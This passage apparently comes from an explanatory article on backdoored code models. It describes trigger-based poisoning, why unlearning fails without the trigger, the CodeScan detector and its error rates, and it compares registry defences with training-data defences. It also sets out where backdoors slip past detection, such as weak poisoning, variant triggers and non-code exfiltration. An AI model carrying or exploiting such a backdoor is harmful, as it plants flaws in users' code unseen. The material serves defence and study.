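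Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples, which takes less compute than retraining it without them. In the earlier example, the model writes "Good morning" after the comment "project heron". A developer who knew this trigger could train the model on more files in which "Hello" follows that comment, but without knowing the trigger they would have nothing specific to correct.

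General training on clean data is a poor substitute for knowing the trigger, since Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor survived such training almost unchanged. Even targeted unlearning could leave the behaviour in place for a slightly different trigger, and developers can only test the variations they think of.

Checking a model for a backdoor is therefore worthwhile even without access to its training data. CodeScan, the scanner from the same 2026 paper, can do this without knowing the trigger. The user chooses a type of security flaw and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a normal model would complete safely. CodeScan adds one word fragment to the end of each program, lets the model continue, and repeats this with other fragments. A poisoned model tends to produce the whole planted passage once it is given the passage's first fragment. If many of the continuations share the same structure,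 a second language model checks whether they contain the flaw.

CodeScan flagged all the poisoned models in the main test. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of clean models, equivalent to two of the 27 in the study. BAIT, an earlier method that looks for identical wording instead of similar structure, recovered the planted code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the correct first fragment.

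The false positives would add up if a company wanted to check for many flaws. CodeScan searches for each type separately, and the researchers tested three. If the error rate stayed the same and the errors were independent, a search for 15 types would wrongly flag a clean model

1 − (1 − 0.0741)¹⁵ ≈ 68%

of the time. A person would then have to examine the suspicious code, which is at least feasible for one model in a way that it isn't for a corpus of billions of files.

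The test models were also trained on data in which 1% to 5% of the samples were poisoned. A backdoor created by a few hundred poisoned files in a web-scale corpus could be weaker and harder to find. CodeScan also looks only for known types of insecure code, so it would not detect an agent that sends customers' details to an attacker.

A company that finds a backdoor in a model it runs on its own servers can protect all its users at once by withdrawing the model, whereas removing a package from PyPI doesn't protect people who have already installed it. If the model's weights are public, its developer can delete the original download but not the copies, as with a package that has thousands of mirrors.

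The following table sets out how far each defence carries over:

| Registry defence | What it relies on | Use for training data | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooldown | Somebody finding the malware during the wait | Waiting months and checking the sources again before release | Partly |
| Advisories | Somebody having identified the malware | Repeatedly checking old snapshots against new lists | Partly: known malware only |
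| Malware scanner | Suspicious operations in the code | Deleting everything flagged, without review | Partly: misses insecure code |
| User reports | People noticing harm | Reports about a finished model's behaviour | Not before training |
| Quarantine by trusted reporters | Experts who search for malware | Leaving reported files out until somebody reviews them | Partly |
| Two-factor login and trusted publishing | Attackers needing someone else's account | Protecting established repositories from hijacking | Partly: no help against new accounts |
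| Attestations | An uncompromised build system | Copying released commits instead of the main branch | Partly: published packages only |
| Hashes | A clean first copy | Preventing changes after the crawl | Fully, but they preserve existing poison |
| Name checks | Victims confusing two names | Checking installation commands and tool names | Not for most code |
| Removal | People getting the package from the registry | Recalling the dataset, then retraining or withdrawing the model | Partly: works best for hosted models |
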